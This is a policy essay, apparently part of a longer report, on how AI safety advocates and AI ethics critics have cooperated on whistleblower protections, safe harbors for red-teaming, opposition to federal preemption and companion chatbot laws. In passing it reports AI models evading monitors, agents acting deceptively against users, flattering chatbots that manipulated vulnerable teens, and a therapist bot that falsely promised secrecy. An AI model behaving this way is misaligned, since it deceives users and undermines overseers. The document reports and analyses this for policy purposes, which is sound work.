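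New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through similar cuts. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless lawmakers replaced its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, compromised, and she signed the bill in December 2025. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and makes large developers pay for a new office to oversee them. But the compromise removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

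### Employees who report what companies leave out

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company follows its own framework. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

The ethics camp learned in December 2020 how exposed insiders are. Google told Gebru, one of the leaders of its ethical AI team, to withdraw "Stochastic Parrots" or remove its employees' names from the paper. She objected, and within days she no longer worked there. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her.

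In 2021, California passed the Silenced No More Act, which stops employers from using non-disclosure agreements to silence workers about harassment and discrimination at work. Ifeoma Ozoma, who had accused Pinterest of racial discrimination, helped to get it passed. But the act gives no similar protection to someone who wants to warn that a product will harm the public.

Safety researchers also found a gap in whistleblower protection. On 4 June 2024, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are not enough because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. The risks described in "Stochastic Parrots" were also unregulated,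 because a company breaks no law simply by training a very large language model.

The signatories asked companies to make four commitments:

1. They would not ban criticism related to risk, or punish it by withholding pay or shares that an employee had already earned.
2. They would let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
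4. They would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The signatories described risks from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction, and their four commitments would protect warnings about any of them. But the three scientists who endorsed the letter, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had all signed the extinction statement or the call for a pause. No one who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots" endorsed it.

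Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May with colleagues from both parties. The bill would give employees and contractors a legal right to report any breach of federal law connected with AI. They could also report a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the failure broke no law. An employer that retaliated would have to reinstate the worker and pay double the lost wages, and no contract could waive these rights.

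The bill covers nearly every kind of AI at almost any private employer. It would protect an engineer who discovered that a health-care program was passing over sick Black patients or that a model was evading its monitors. It would do less for someone worried about a legal harm that endangers nobody's health, such as a chatbot repeating demeaning stereotypes.

The bill would not have protected Gebru's paper either, because it covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company, and she wanted to publish her findings. The fourth commitment in *A Right to Warn* comes closer to what she needed, but no legislature has adopted it.

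Grassley's bill has a mix of supporters. In a letter to the senator whose committee is handling it, 22 groups cited both engineers who exposed powerful models released without safeguards and former staff who revealed data on digital harm to young people. The signatories listed in the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* include Encode and the Secure AI Project, but also the National Employment Law Project, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Public Knowledge. The AI Now Institute and Gebru's institute are not on the list. Despite the 22 groups' support, the bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

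SB 53 gives some employees new protection. California already protected employees who reported illegal conduct to the authorities. As LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, this now covers any employee who reports a large developer for misleading the public about catastrophic risk or breaking its own framework, because SB 53 makes both illegal. Employees whose jobs involve critical safety incidents are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the duty to inform staff of their rights.

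These protections have severe limits, though. LawAI notes that a danger to 49 people would not qualify, and that a $10,000 fine for retaliation would do little to deter a company worth billions, although a worker could also sue for damages. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill late in the process, which hurt both camps, because AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous abilities, and contractors also do much of the low-paid work of labelling data and screening abusive material.

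The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section because lawmakers removed it before the final vote. MultiState reports that Bores thought New York's labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct. His reasoning has some merit, since according to LawAI, New York's general law covers contractors and protects reports of serious danger, even when only one person is at risk. A contractor in New York who reports that a program is denying patients urgent treatment may therefore have better protection than one in California, although neither state's AI law mentions such a program.

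### Outsiders who test the products

The artist Reid Southen helped show that the image generator Midjourney reproduces copyrighted pictures, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the testing account without warning. In March 2024, Southen and 22 co-authors responded with *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which proposed protections for independent testers. They knew of similar suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Most companies' terms of service forbid much red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.

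Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two safe harbors, which are promises not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Under the legal safe harbor, companies would not sue good-faith researchers under American laws against hacking and bypassing copyright controls. Under the technical one, companies would not suspend these researchers' accounts. To support this, either an independent body would approve researchers in advance, or researchers could appeal a suspension through a transparent process.

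In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and leave other people's data alone. The promise would not protect fraudsters, because fraud would break the rules. A company also could not decide alone whether someone had acted in good faith, a power Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

The two camps' interests are closest here, because the same terms of service obstruct both. A researcher can lose an account for testing whether a chatbot will produce racist abuse or whether it will help with a nerve agent. The proposal would protect both kinds of testing, since it covers all output that a company's own policy prohibits.

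Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed the accompanying open letter. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) singles out signatories known for work on accountability and evaluation, including Deborah Raji, who audits biased systems, and Julia Angwin, a journalist who investigated risk scores in criminal courts. The idea also draws on earlier work in the ethics camp. ARVA, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, credited the Algorithmic Justice League's work on rewards for people who find harmful algorithms.

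The proposal is linked to the safety camp mainly by its subject. Several of the researchers who wrote it had studied how to bypass a model's safeguards, which matters to anyone worried about weapons. But two of its other co-authors, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, are prominent sceptics of the claim that AI could cause human extinction. The proposal is therefore better evidence that people with different reasons can agree on a measure than that the two camps negotiated one.

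Companies responded a little. After reading an early draft of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, though the paper notes that the scope remained unclear.

Longpre and others argued in 2025 that the ways of reporting flaws in AI were neither simple nor compatible with one another, and proposed a broad definition of a flaw that covers safety, security and other undesirable effects. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts and built a reporting tool based on that definition. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. One form had 53 fields and another had seven, and a researcher whose attack worked on several companies' models had to notify each company separately.

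The new tool accepts every kind of flaw. Users first indicate whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence. The tool can then send one report to many developers, security agencies and public databases. An ethics researcher could use it to report a discriminatory answer, and a safety researcher could use it to report a model that helps with cyberattacks. Longpre and colleagues still call safe harbor protections "essential", more than two years after the open letter.

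Even a complete safe harbor would leave two gaps, because it protects only people who test products already on the market. Safety advocates also fear models that a company uses only internally, which no outsider can reach. Ethics researchers want to examine the programs that score benefit claims, but welfare agencies do not offer the public accounts for using them.

### Systems the state laws leave out

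| Measure | AI systems covered | Harms covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | Products that outsiders can use | Any flaw | Voluntary, with limited adoption |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Nearly all AI | Breaches of federal law, and dangers to safety, health or national security | In a Senate committee in June 2026 |
| SB 53 | Frontier models | Mainly catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
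| RAISE Act | Frontier models in New York | Mainly catastrophic risk | In force from January 2027 |

Only the two narrow measures have become law, though the two broad ones would serve both camps. Narrow laws are easier to pass because they burden few companies. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two publicly known developers above California's computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and it classed only OpenAI as large. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

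California's SB 53 would not have applied to a case like the Dutch scandal over wrongly accused families, because the tax authority's risk profiles were far too small to count as a frontier model. Even if a frontier model had done the same work, it would not have triggered the law's rules on catastrophe. The families lost their money through thousands of separate decisions rather than a single incident, and officials were carrying out a policy, so no weapon, autonomous crime or escape from control was involved. The same would be true of a program that rejects job applicants or sends police to the wrong neighbourhoods.

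The thresholds also exclude some harms that safety advocates fear. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe results from many smaller disruptions, none of which has to kill 50 people. LawAI adds that the definition leaves out a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, no matter how much damage it does.

Other laws partly fill the gap. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025), most state AI laws deal with subjects such as bias and discrimination, which makes the RAISE Act an exception. MultiState reports that in 2025 New York also required state agencies to publish a list of their automated decision-making tools. California already required an inventory of the high-risk systems its agencies use, and documentation of the data behind generative AI. These laws cover systems that SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not. But a family can learn from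 a list only that a program exists, and they also need to know how often it is wrong.

### How far the cooperation went

This alliance has reached the second step, a joint signature, on the four-step scale of reciprocation. Safety groups signed the letter supporting Grassley's bill alongside organisations that defend workers, consumers and civil liberties. *A Right to Warn* named inequality among the risks but reached only the first step, because nobody from the ethics camp joined its signatories.

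Economic Security California Action, an economic justice group, sponsored California's SB 53 with Encode and the Secure AI Project. Sponsoring a bill takes staff time, so this is some evidence of the third step, shared work. If the state provides the money, the law also requires a plan for a public computing cluster and reserves six of the 14 seats on the planning body for labour organisations and for public interest advocates such as ethicists. But the group is an ally from outside the dispute, and its sponsorship is not evidence that critics such as Gebru or Bender accepted the offer.

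Neither camp has reached the fourth step by making a concession to the other. Safety advocates accepted a New York law without the ban on dangerous releases, but that was a concession to Hochul. They would be making one to the ethics camp if they insisted that the next such law also cover the programs that decide on benefits, jobs and policing, even if the bill lost some votes as a result.

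## The joint defence of state AI laws

In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. When Congress overrides state laws, which is called federal preemption, it usually replaces them with federal rules, but this proposal offered almost none. It would have suspended state laws on biased hiring programs, sexual deepfakes and children's chatbots, as well as any future state laws on frontier models. AI safety advocates and ethics critics therefore each had a reason to defend the laws that the other group favoured.

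### The ten-year moratorium

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium on 14 May as part of a large budget bill. Five days later about 140 organisations, led by the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, sent Congress a letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). Most of the letter's examples would have been familiar to the ethics camp, such as biased medical decisions and deepfakes of women and girls. But one sentence listed unfair rents and civil rights violations together with cyberattacks on infrastructure and the production of biological weapons. The signatories wrote that they were "united" on this provision, though they expected to disagree about other parts of the budget bill.

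Encode, the youth movement that co-sponsored SB 53, helped lead a second letter two days later. According to Common Sense Media (2025), 77 groups signed the letter, which focused on children but also defended whistleblower protections. In June, more than 50 civil rights organisations wrote separately to the Senate. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) names the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights as the organiser and lists the NAACP among the signatories.

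Senate Republicans then rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband funding. On 1 July the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

The coalition can't take all the credit, because state officials had their own reasons to object to losing power. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, the National Conference of State Legislatures calls the provision a "clear overreach". Such a lopsided vote also gives little indication of which argument persuaded whom.

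### New attempts, from the defence bill to the FRONTIER Act

By November, Republicans were again looking for votes for preemption, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. This time they hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) announced another joint letter, which reused the sentence about rents and biological weapons. Members of Congress also defended Utah's rules on mental health chatbots alongside SB 53 in a letter (Matsui, 2025). The defence bill's text came out on 7 December without preemption.

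Four days later President Trump signed an executive order instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the order's two main tools. A Justice Department task force has the sole job of challenging state AI laws, and states with "onerous" laws lose access to some broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

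Butler's point is about legal authority, but the expense of a lawsuit may also lead a state to retreat. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a law against algorithmic bias, in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law based on notices. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The act had been controversial from the start, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. Still, the ethics camp lost much of an important law while Illinois was joining California and New York in regulating frontier models.

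The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Transformer reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had broken with her party and was open to negotiating. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation could override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

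Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a more serious proposal, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered its release on 4 June. The act would stop states, for three years, from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal regulation in return. Frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report dangerous incidents and admit independent auditors, under a federal agency with $100 million a year.

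On 23 July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill would bar new state obligations on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would not block protections for minors, rules for businesses that use AI, or laws that apply to everyone. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

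Then the Democrats won the House in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law sets a minimum and any state law that protects people better survives. Under a federal ceiling, a state could not require stricter audits than Congress did. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast expected the rewritten bill to come before the new House in January.

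### Who signed with whom

| Date | Organisers | Size | Signatories included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2025 | Demand Progress | About 140 groups | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Distributed AI Research Institute, Data & Society, Leadership Conference, Consumer Federation of America, Service Employees International Union (SEIU) |
| 21 May 2025 | Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay, Young People's Alliance | 77 | The four organisers |
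| June 2025 | Leadership Conference | More than 50 | NAACP, Color Of Change, Public Citizen |
| 19 November 2025 | Demand Progress | More than 250 | Mozilla, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, Friends of the Earth |
| Spring 2026 | Economic Policy Institute, AFL-CIO Tech Institute, We Build Progress, Workshop | 40, later 42 | Encode, ARI, Future of Life Institute, Data & Society, Leadership Conference, SEIU |
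| June 2026 | Demand Progress | More than 130 | Alliance for Secure AI, AI Now Institute, Data & Society, Consumer Federation of America, SEIU |

The first letter matters most to the dispute between the camps because Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute signed it alongside Encode and ARI, two groups that campaign for rules on frontier models. The institute did not sign the letter supporting Senator Grassley's whistleblower bill. It was willing to join safety groups when the threat covered laws it cared about and signing did not require it to endorse a claim about extinction. The two best-known safety organisations, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, did not sign the first letter.

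Groups also signed separate letters, but mostly in addition to signing joint ones. The Leadership Conference signed the first letter before organising its own, and Public Citizen signed both. A separate letter lets civil rights groups explain in their own terms what they would lose, without having to mention biological weapons.

In spring 2026, the safety groups supported a labour letter built around other organisations' priorities. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) deals with discrimination, workplace surveillance and livelihoods, and asks that federal law be "a floor, not a ceiling". It doesn't mention catastrophe. Encode and ARI still signed it, and the Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter had gone to Congress. Signing late took little commitment, but the text contained nothing for the Future of Life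 Institute's own main cause.

The reverse happened in September 2026, when consumer groups moved towards the safety camp's view of the danger after a summer of accidents with AI agents. Twenty organisations told Senate leaders that the most advanced systems posed catastrophic and plausibly existential risks. They asked for binding federal standards and independent audits, with states free to go further. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Demand Progress's political arm. The AI Now Institute, Data & Society and Gebru's institute, the research institutes closest to the ethics camp, did not sign, and neither did any union.

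Some progressives were openly scornful. A day before that letter, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* why anyone should panic when existing laws were available.

### What progressive groups asked of candidates

On 7 October 2026 Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The same day, the super PAC Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, announced $1.2 million in advertising against three candidates. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, names them as Republicans Aaron Flint and Jay Feely and Democratic congressman Jimmy Gomez of California.

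All three had support from Leading the Future, a super PAC that had raised more than $140 million, much of it from the AI industry. In April, in The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), 14 groups working on child safety, disability rights, technology and AI safety had already urged several Democrats, including Gomez, to reject the super PAC's endorsement because the PAC favoured preemption.

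A candidate who promises "safety regulations" may mean rules for chatbots or for superintelligence. Catastrophe appears to be a minor part of the Guardrails agenda. *Who we are*, a page published under the Guardrails Alliance's name, has a section headed "Workers come first", followed by sections on children and on communities that oppose data centres. Guardrails Action also signed the June letter against the Great American AI Act. The letter covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons alongside sexualised chatbots, deepfakes and biased decisions in hiring and medicine, but not AI that escapes human control, which is what many in the safety camp fear most.

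### Would anyone accept preemption for the right price?

The Great American AI Act was tempting to AI safety advocates because it offered federal audits of frontier developers in exchange for giving up state laws that mattered mostly to other people. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet introduced. But Bullock (2026) concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

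Bullock saw a problem in the breadth of the word "development". Suppose a state forbids chatbots to have sexual conversations with children. The law appears to regulate a product in use, but if a company can comply only by retraining the model, a court may decide that the law regulates development. Bullock cites a Supreme Court case about a California ban on selling certain pig meat. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the court struck down the sales ban because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated.

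By this reasoning, Bullock expected the draft to override a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, California's law on disclosing training data and Colorado's rewritten law. It might also override many state laws on children's chatbots. The two camps' laws were vulnerable for the same technical reason. The coalition made the same argument as Bullock in *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, pointing out that a company has to train a model not to explain how to build a bioweapon and an algorithm not to deny loans by race.

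Bullock was willing to make a smaller trade. He thought an overwhelming majority of the safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk, and did so with stronger federal ones. He expected other opponents, including child safety advocates, to do the same. This is one researcher's forecast rather than a pledge by any organisation, and such a trade would leave other existing state laws in place. But it would give the safety groups less reason to help when Congress next tried to override a state law on discrimination. Child safety groups could also leave the coalition once a bill exempted protections for minors, as the FRONTIER Act does.

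Bullock rejected the broader trade less out of loyalty than because he thought it politically senseless to override laws with powerful supporters and give those supporters nothing. He was more concerned that the draft would stop states from passing new laws between 2027 and 2029, when he expected AI to be more dangerous.

The other partners sharply criticised the draft itself. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". The groups in Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* liked some of the federal rules but objected to giving up state laws in exchange. A safety group quoted by Roll Call complained instead that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

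Encode, ARI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are missing from the June letter, but other evidence suggests that they were not trying to keep room to negotiate. Encode and ARI had backed a petition, with Demand Progress and Public Citizen, urging Trahan not to sponsor a preemption bill. In September both groups, along with the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, asked the Senate to let states exceed any federal standard.

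None of these letters opposes preemption in all circumstances, however. The June signatories wanted "far stronger protections" in each area before Congress removed a state law, and the September signatories objected to exchanging strong state laws for weaker federal ones. A bill with strict frontier rules might satisfy a safety group while a union or a civil rights group still lacked the protections it wanted. A federal floor would avoid a choice between state and federal protections by leaving more protective state laws in force, although someone would have to decide which laws qualified.

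### Two steps with the critics, three with other partners

The alliance between the safety and ethics camps reached the second step, a joint signature, on the four-step scale of reciprocation. Gebru's institute signed with Encode in 2025, and the AI Now Institute signed with the Alliance for Secure AI in 2026. The safety side reached the third step with consumer and child safety groups, because Encode spent staff time organising letters and a petition with them.

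The fourth step, a concession on one's own priorities, is harder to establish. Safety groups that opposed the Great American AI Act turned down federal audits they wanted, but they were also protecting their own state laws. They would clearly be making a concession if they refused a bill with strong frontier rules solely because it overrode state laws on discrimination.

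## Child safety and companion chatbots as common ground

Several of the state laws that the coalition defended deal with companion chatbots, AI programs that play a friend, a partner or a therapist. Parents can name the children they believe these programs harmed and show lawmakers the conversations, so lawmakers don't have to rely on predictions about the future. Safety researchers have a separate concern, which is that companies train chatbots to please people and can't fully predict what they will write. The researchers fear a larger version of this problem in more capable machines.

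### The cases against Character.AI and OpenAI

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She accused the company of abusing him sexually and emotionally through its chatbots. Character.AI let users invent characters and hold long conversations with them, and said the service was safe for users 13 and older. But Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that journalists found chatbots on the service that were devoted to suicide, self-harm and eating disorders and were open to minors.

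The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit best known for criticising addictive social media, advised Garcia's legal team on the technology. Its co-founder Tristan Harris had signed the March 2023 call for a pause, so the organisation already had a link to the safety camp.

In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. More families sued, and in 2026 Character.AI settled their cases for an undisclosed amount before any jury could decide whether its chatbots had caused the deaths.

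Character.AI announced its bankruptcy that October. Lawsuits had left it with large legal bills, but it had also been spending far more on running its platform than it earned. Its remaining assets included its AI models and the accounts of about 21 million users, at least 2.1 million of them minors. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that during tests by two consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist had promised that whatever the user shared would stay "just between you and me". About 40 attorneys general objected to the bankruptcy sale. Jones wanted the court to delay it until someone had established whether the company had a legal right to the data behind its models.

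The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) names the winner as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a shell company that an investment firm had arranged funding for only weeks before. Character.AI says it will not hand over the accounts and data of users under 18. In early December the sale still needed the court's approval. AI safety advocates and ethics critics both want developers to be liable for harm. The bankruptcy is a warning to both, because a company can settle, fail and sell its models to a buyer who made none of the original promises.

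The issue reached OpenAI, one of the laboratories that the safety camp worries about most, in August 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, sued the company over his suicide, which they blamed on his conversations with ChatGPT. Many other families and users have sued since. California's courts have combined a number of these private suits into one proceeding, which was still receiving new cases in October 2026, when Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

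Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses their complaints in detail. The complaints raise both camps' concerns. The states accuse the company of exposing children to content that encourages violence and suicide, and of collecting their data without proper consent. They also cite AI agents that commit computer crimes or act deceptively against their users' intentions, and Iowa added a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

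### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Developers train a chatbot partly by rewarding replies that people rate highly, and a company may also favour whatever keeps users coming back. Ratings and repeat use are proxies for what a person needs. A lonely 14-year-old may prefer a chatbot that agrees with everything and never ends the conversation. Training on such preferences produces flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, even if no engineer intended it. The health-care program had the same kind of fault, because it also relied on a proxy for what people needed.

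The analogy also holds for control. A developer can't write a rule for every conversation, so it trains a chatbot on examples and adds guardrails. In their complaints, the states point out that some of OpenAI's guardrails are easy to get round, and accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next without enough testing. Safety researchers expect the same haste to be much more dangerous with more capable systems.

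However, the companies could correct their chatbots when they chose to. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, days after releasing it. Later that year Character.AI moved to stop minors from chatting with its characters. Both companies can be criticised for acting late, but their chatbots did not prevent them from acting, whereas the systems in the extinction argument would prevent their developers from doing so.

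It is also unclear how much of the harm came from a failure of control. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent. Character.AI's founders said that users should decide what the service was for. If a company wanted children to become attached to its product and they did, the product worked as intended. That would make the chatbots a better example for the ethics critics, who blame the people who build and profit from a system, than for the safety camp.

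The October complaints avoid this dispute. Their main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe, and they treat both flattering chatbots and rogue agents as evidence that this was untrue, without claiming that the two have the same technical fault. A judge or a campaigner from either camp can accept that argument without any opinion about superintelligence.

The analogy is weakest on remedies. Keeping children away from companion chatbots would prevent much of the harm in these cases but would do nothing about a dangerous model that a company sells to adults or uses internally.

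### Two California laws and two stalled bills

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take breaks and that the chatbot is a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. The same month, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill co-sponsored by Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group.

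A stricter law, SB 1119, which lawmakers named after Adam Raine, followed on 10 September 2026. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies could be liable if they fail to act. They must also look for safety risks before offering a product to young people and submit to independent audits.

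Those last two duties are close to what the safety camp wants for frontier models. SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, so California has imposed a stricter check on chatbots for children than on models that might help someone make a biological weapon. This suggests that child safety can win support for requirements the safety camp also wants, though extending them to catastrophic risk would still take a separate law.

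| Measure | What it would do for minors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | Reminders to take breaks, and a procedure for suicidal users of any age | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 1119, California | Time limits, alerts to parents, independent audits | Signed in September 2026 |
| GUARD Act, federal | Ban on AI companions for under-18s | Passed committee in April 2026, awaiting a Senate vote in late June |
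| SB 482, Florida | No companion account without a parent's permission | Died in the state House in March 2026 |

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with senators from both parties, and bereaved parents attended the announcement. It would ban AI companions for minors, require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human, and create new crimes. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from his office, lists penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, with parents watching. In August, another set of children's bills, covering chatbots and addictive design, cleared a Senate committee. In *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, Law360 expected a clash with a package the House had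 already passed, which several senators called "toothless".

Florida's Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights had unusually broad support, from the state's union federation to the Christian Family Coalition. Governor Ron DeSantis backed it, and the state Senate passed it by 35 votes to 2. But the House speaker, Daniel Perez, insisted that AI was a federal matter, and the Trump administration contacted him to discourage the bill. It died on 13 March. DeSantis then tried to revive it in a special session, though News From The States' *Florida’s AI Bill of Rights* described its chances as poor.

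Humans First, one of the groups that campaigned for the Florida bill, began as a project of the Center for AI Safety and later became independent. Its staff come from both the left and the right. Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, led a delegation to Perez's office to demand a vote. Alexander McCoy, its "Left Coalition Director", talks about making "weird bedfellows" in the fight against large AI companies.

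### Who would have to prove their age

A company can't keep minors out unless it knows who is a minor, so it has to check adults too. If it uses identity documents, it creates records that link real people to their private conversations. Spitfire News reports that hackers have already stolen such data about tens of thousands of people, and warns that governments could also misuse it. Many people in the ethics camp consider surveillance a present harm, and a law of this kind would increase it while reducing the harm to minors.

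The conflict was visible at a Humans First town hall in Manhattan in March 2026. When the organisers asked who was worried about mass surveillance, nearly everyone raised a hand. The organisers also supported the Florida bill, which would probably have required age checks.

Other critics object to excluding children at all. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, argues that the federal bill violates free speech and takes the decision away from parents, and that many companions can help minors as tutors, coaches or therapists. The Character.AI therapist that promised secrecy is a reason to doubt the claim about therapists, but a ban would remove careful products along with careless ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar complaint about another federal bill, the CHATBOT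 Act. Its article *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) objects that the bill would impose the same arrangement on every household.

Lawmakers can, however, regulate chatbots without age checks. A rule that no chatbot may pose as a licensed therapist protects both adults and children without requiring anyone to show identification. Concern for privacy also need not mean opposing regulation, since the privacy group EPIC has published a model bill against chatbot harms. Regulation is more difficult when adults may lawfully want something that children should not have, such as sexual role play. Lawmakers then have to accept some form of age check or restrict adults too.

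### Children as a vehicle

Humans First is the obvious example for anyone who suspects safety groups of using children to advance another cause. It calls itself a grassroots organisation, but an organiser told Spitfire News, when asked, that it originated at the Center for AI Safety. According to the article, critics have called the center and similar groups a "smokescreen" for the largest AI companies, which the groups deny.

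The evidence doesn't fit that accusation well. Humans First asks politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Its organisers were also open about the fear behind the campaign, telling the Manhattan audience that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone. They were less open about the Florida bill, which came up only briefly in answer to a question. The audience appeared to lean left, and the bill's best-known supporter was a Republican governor.

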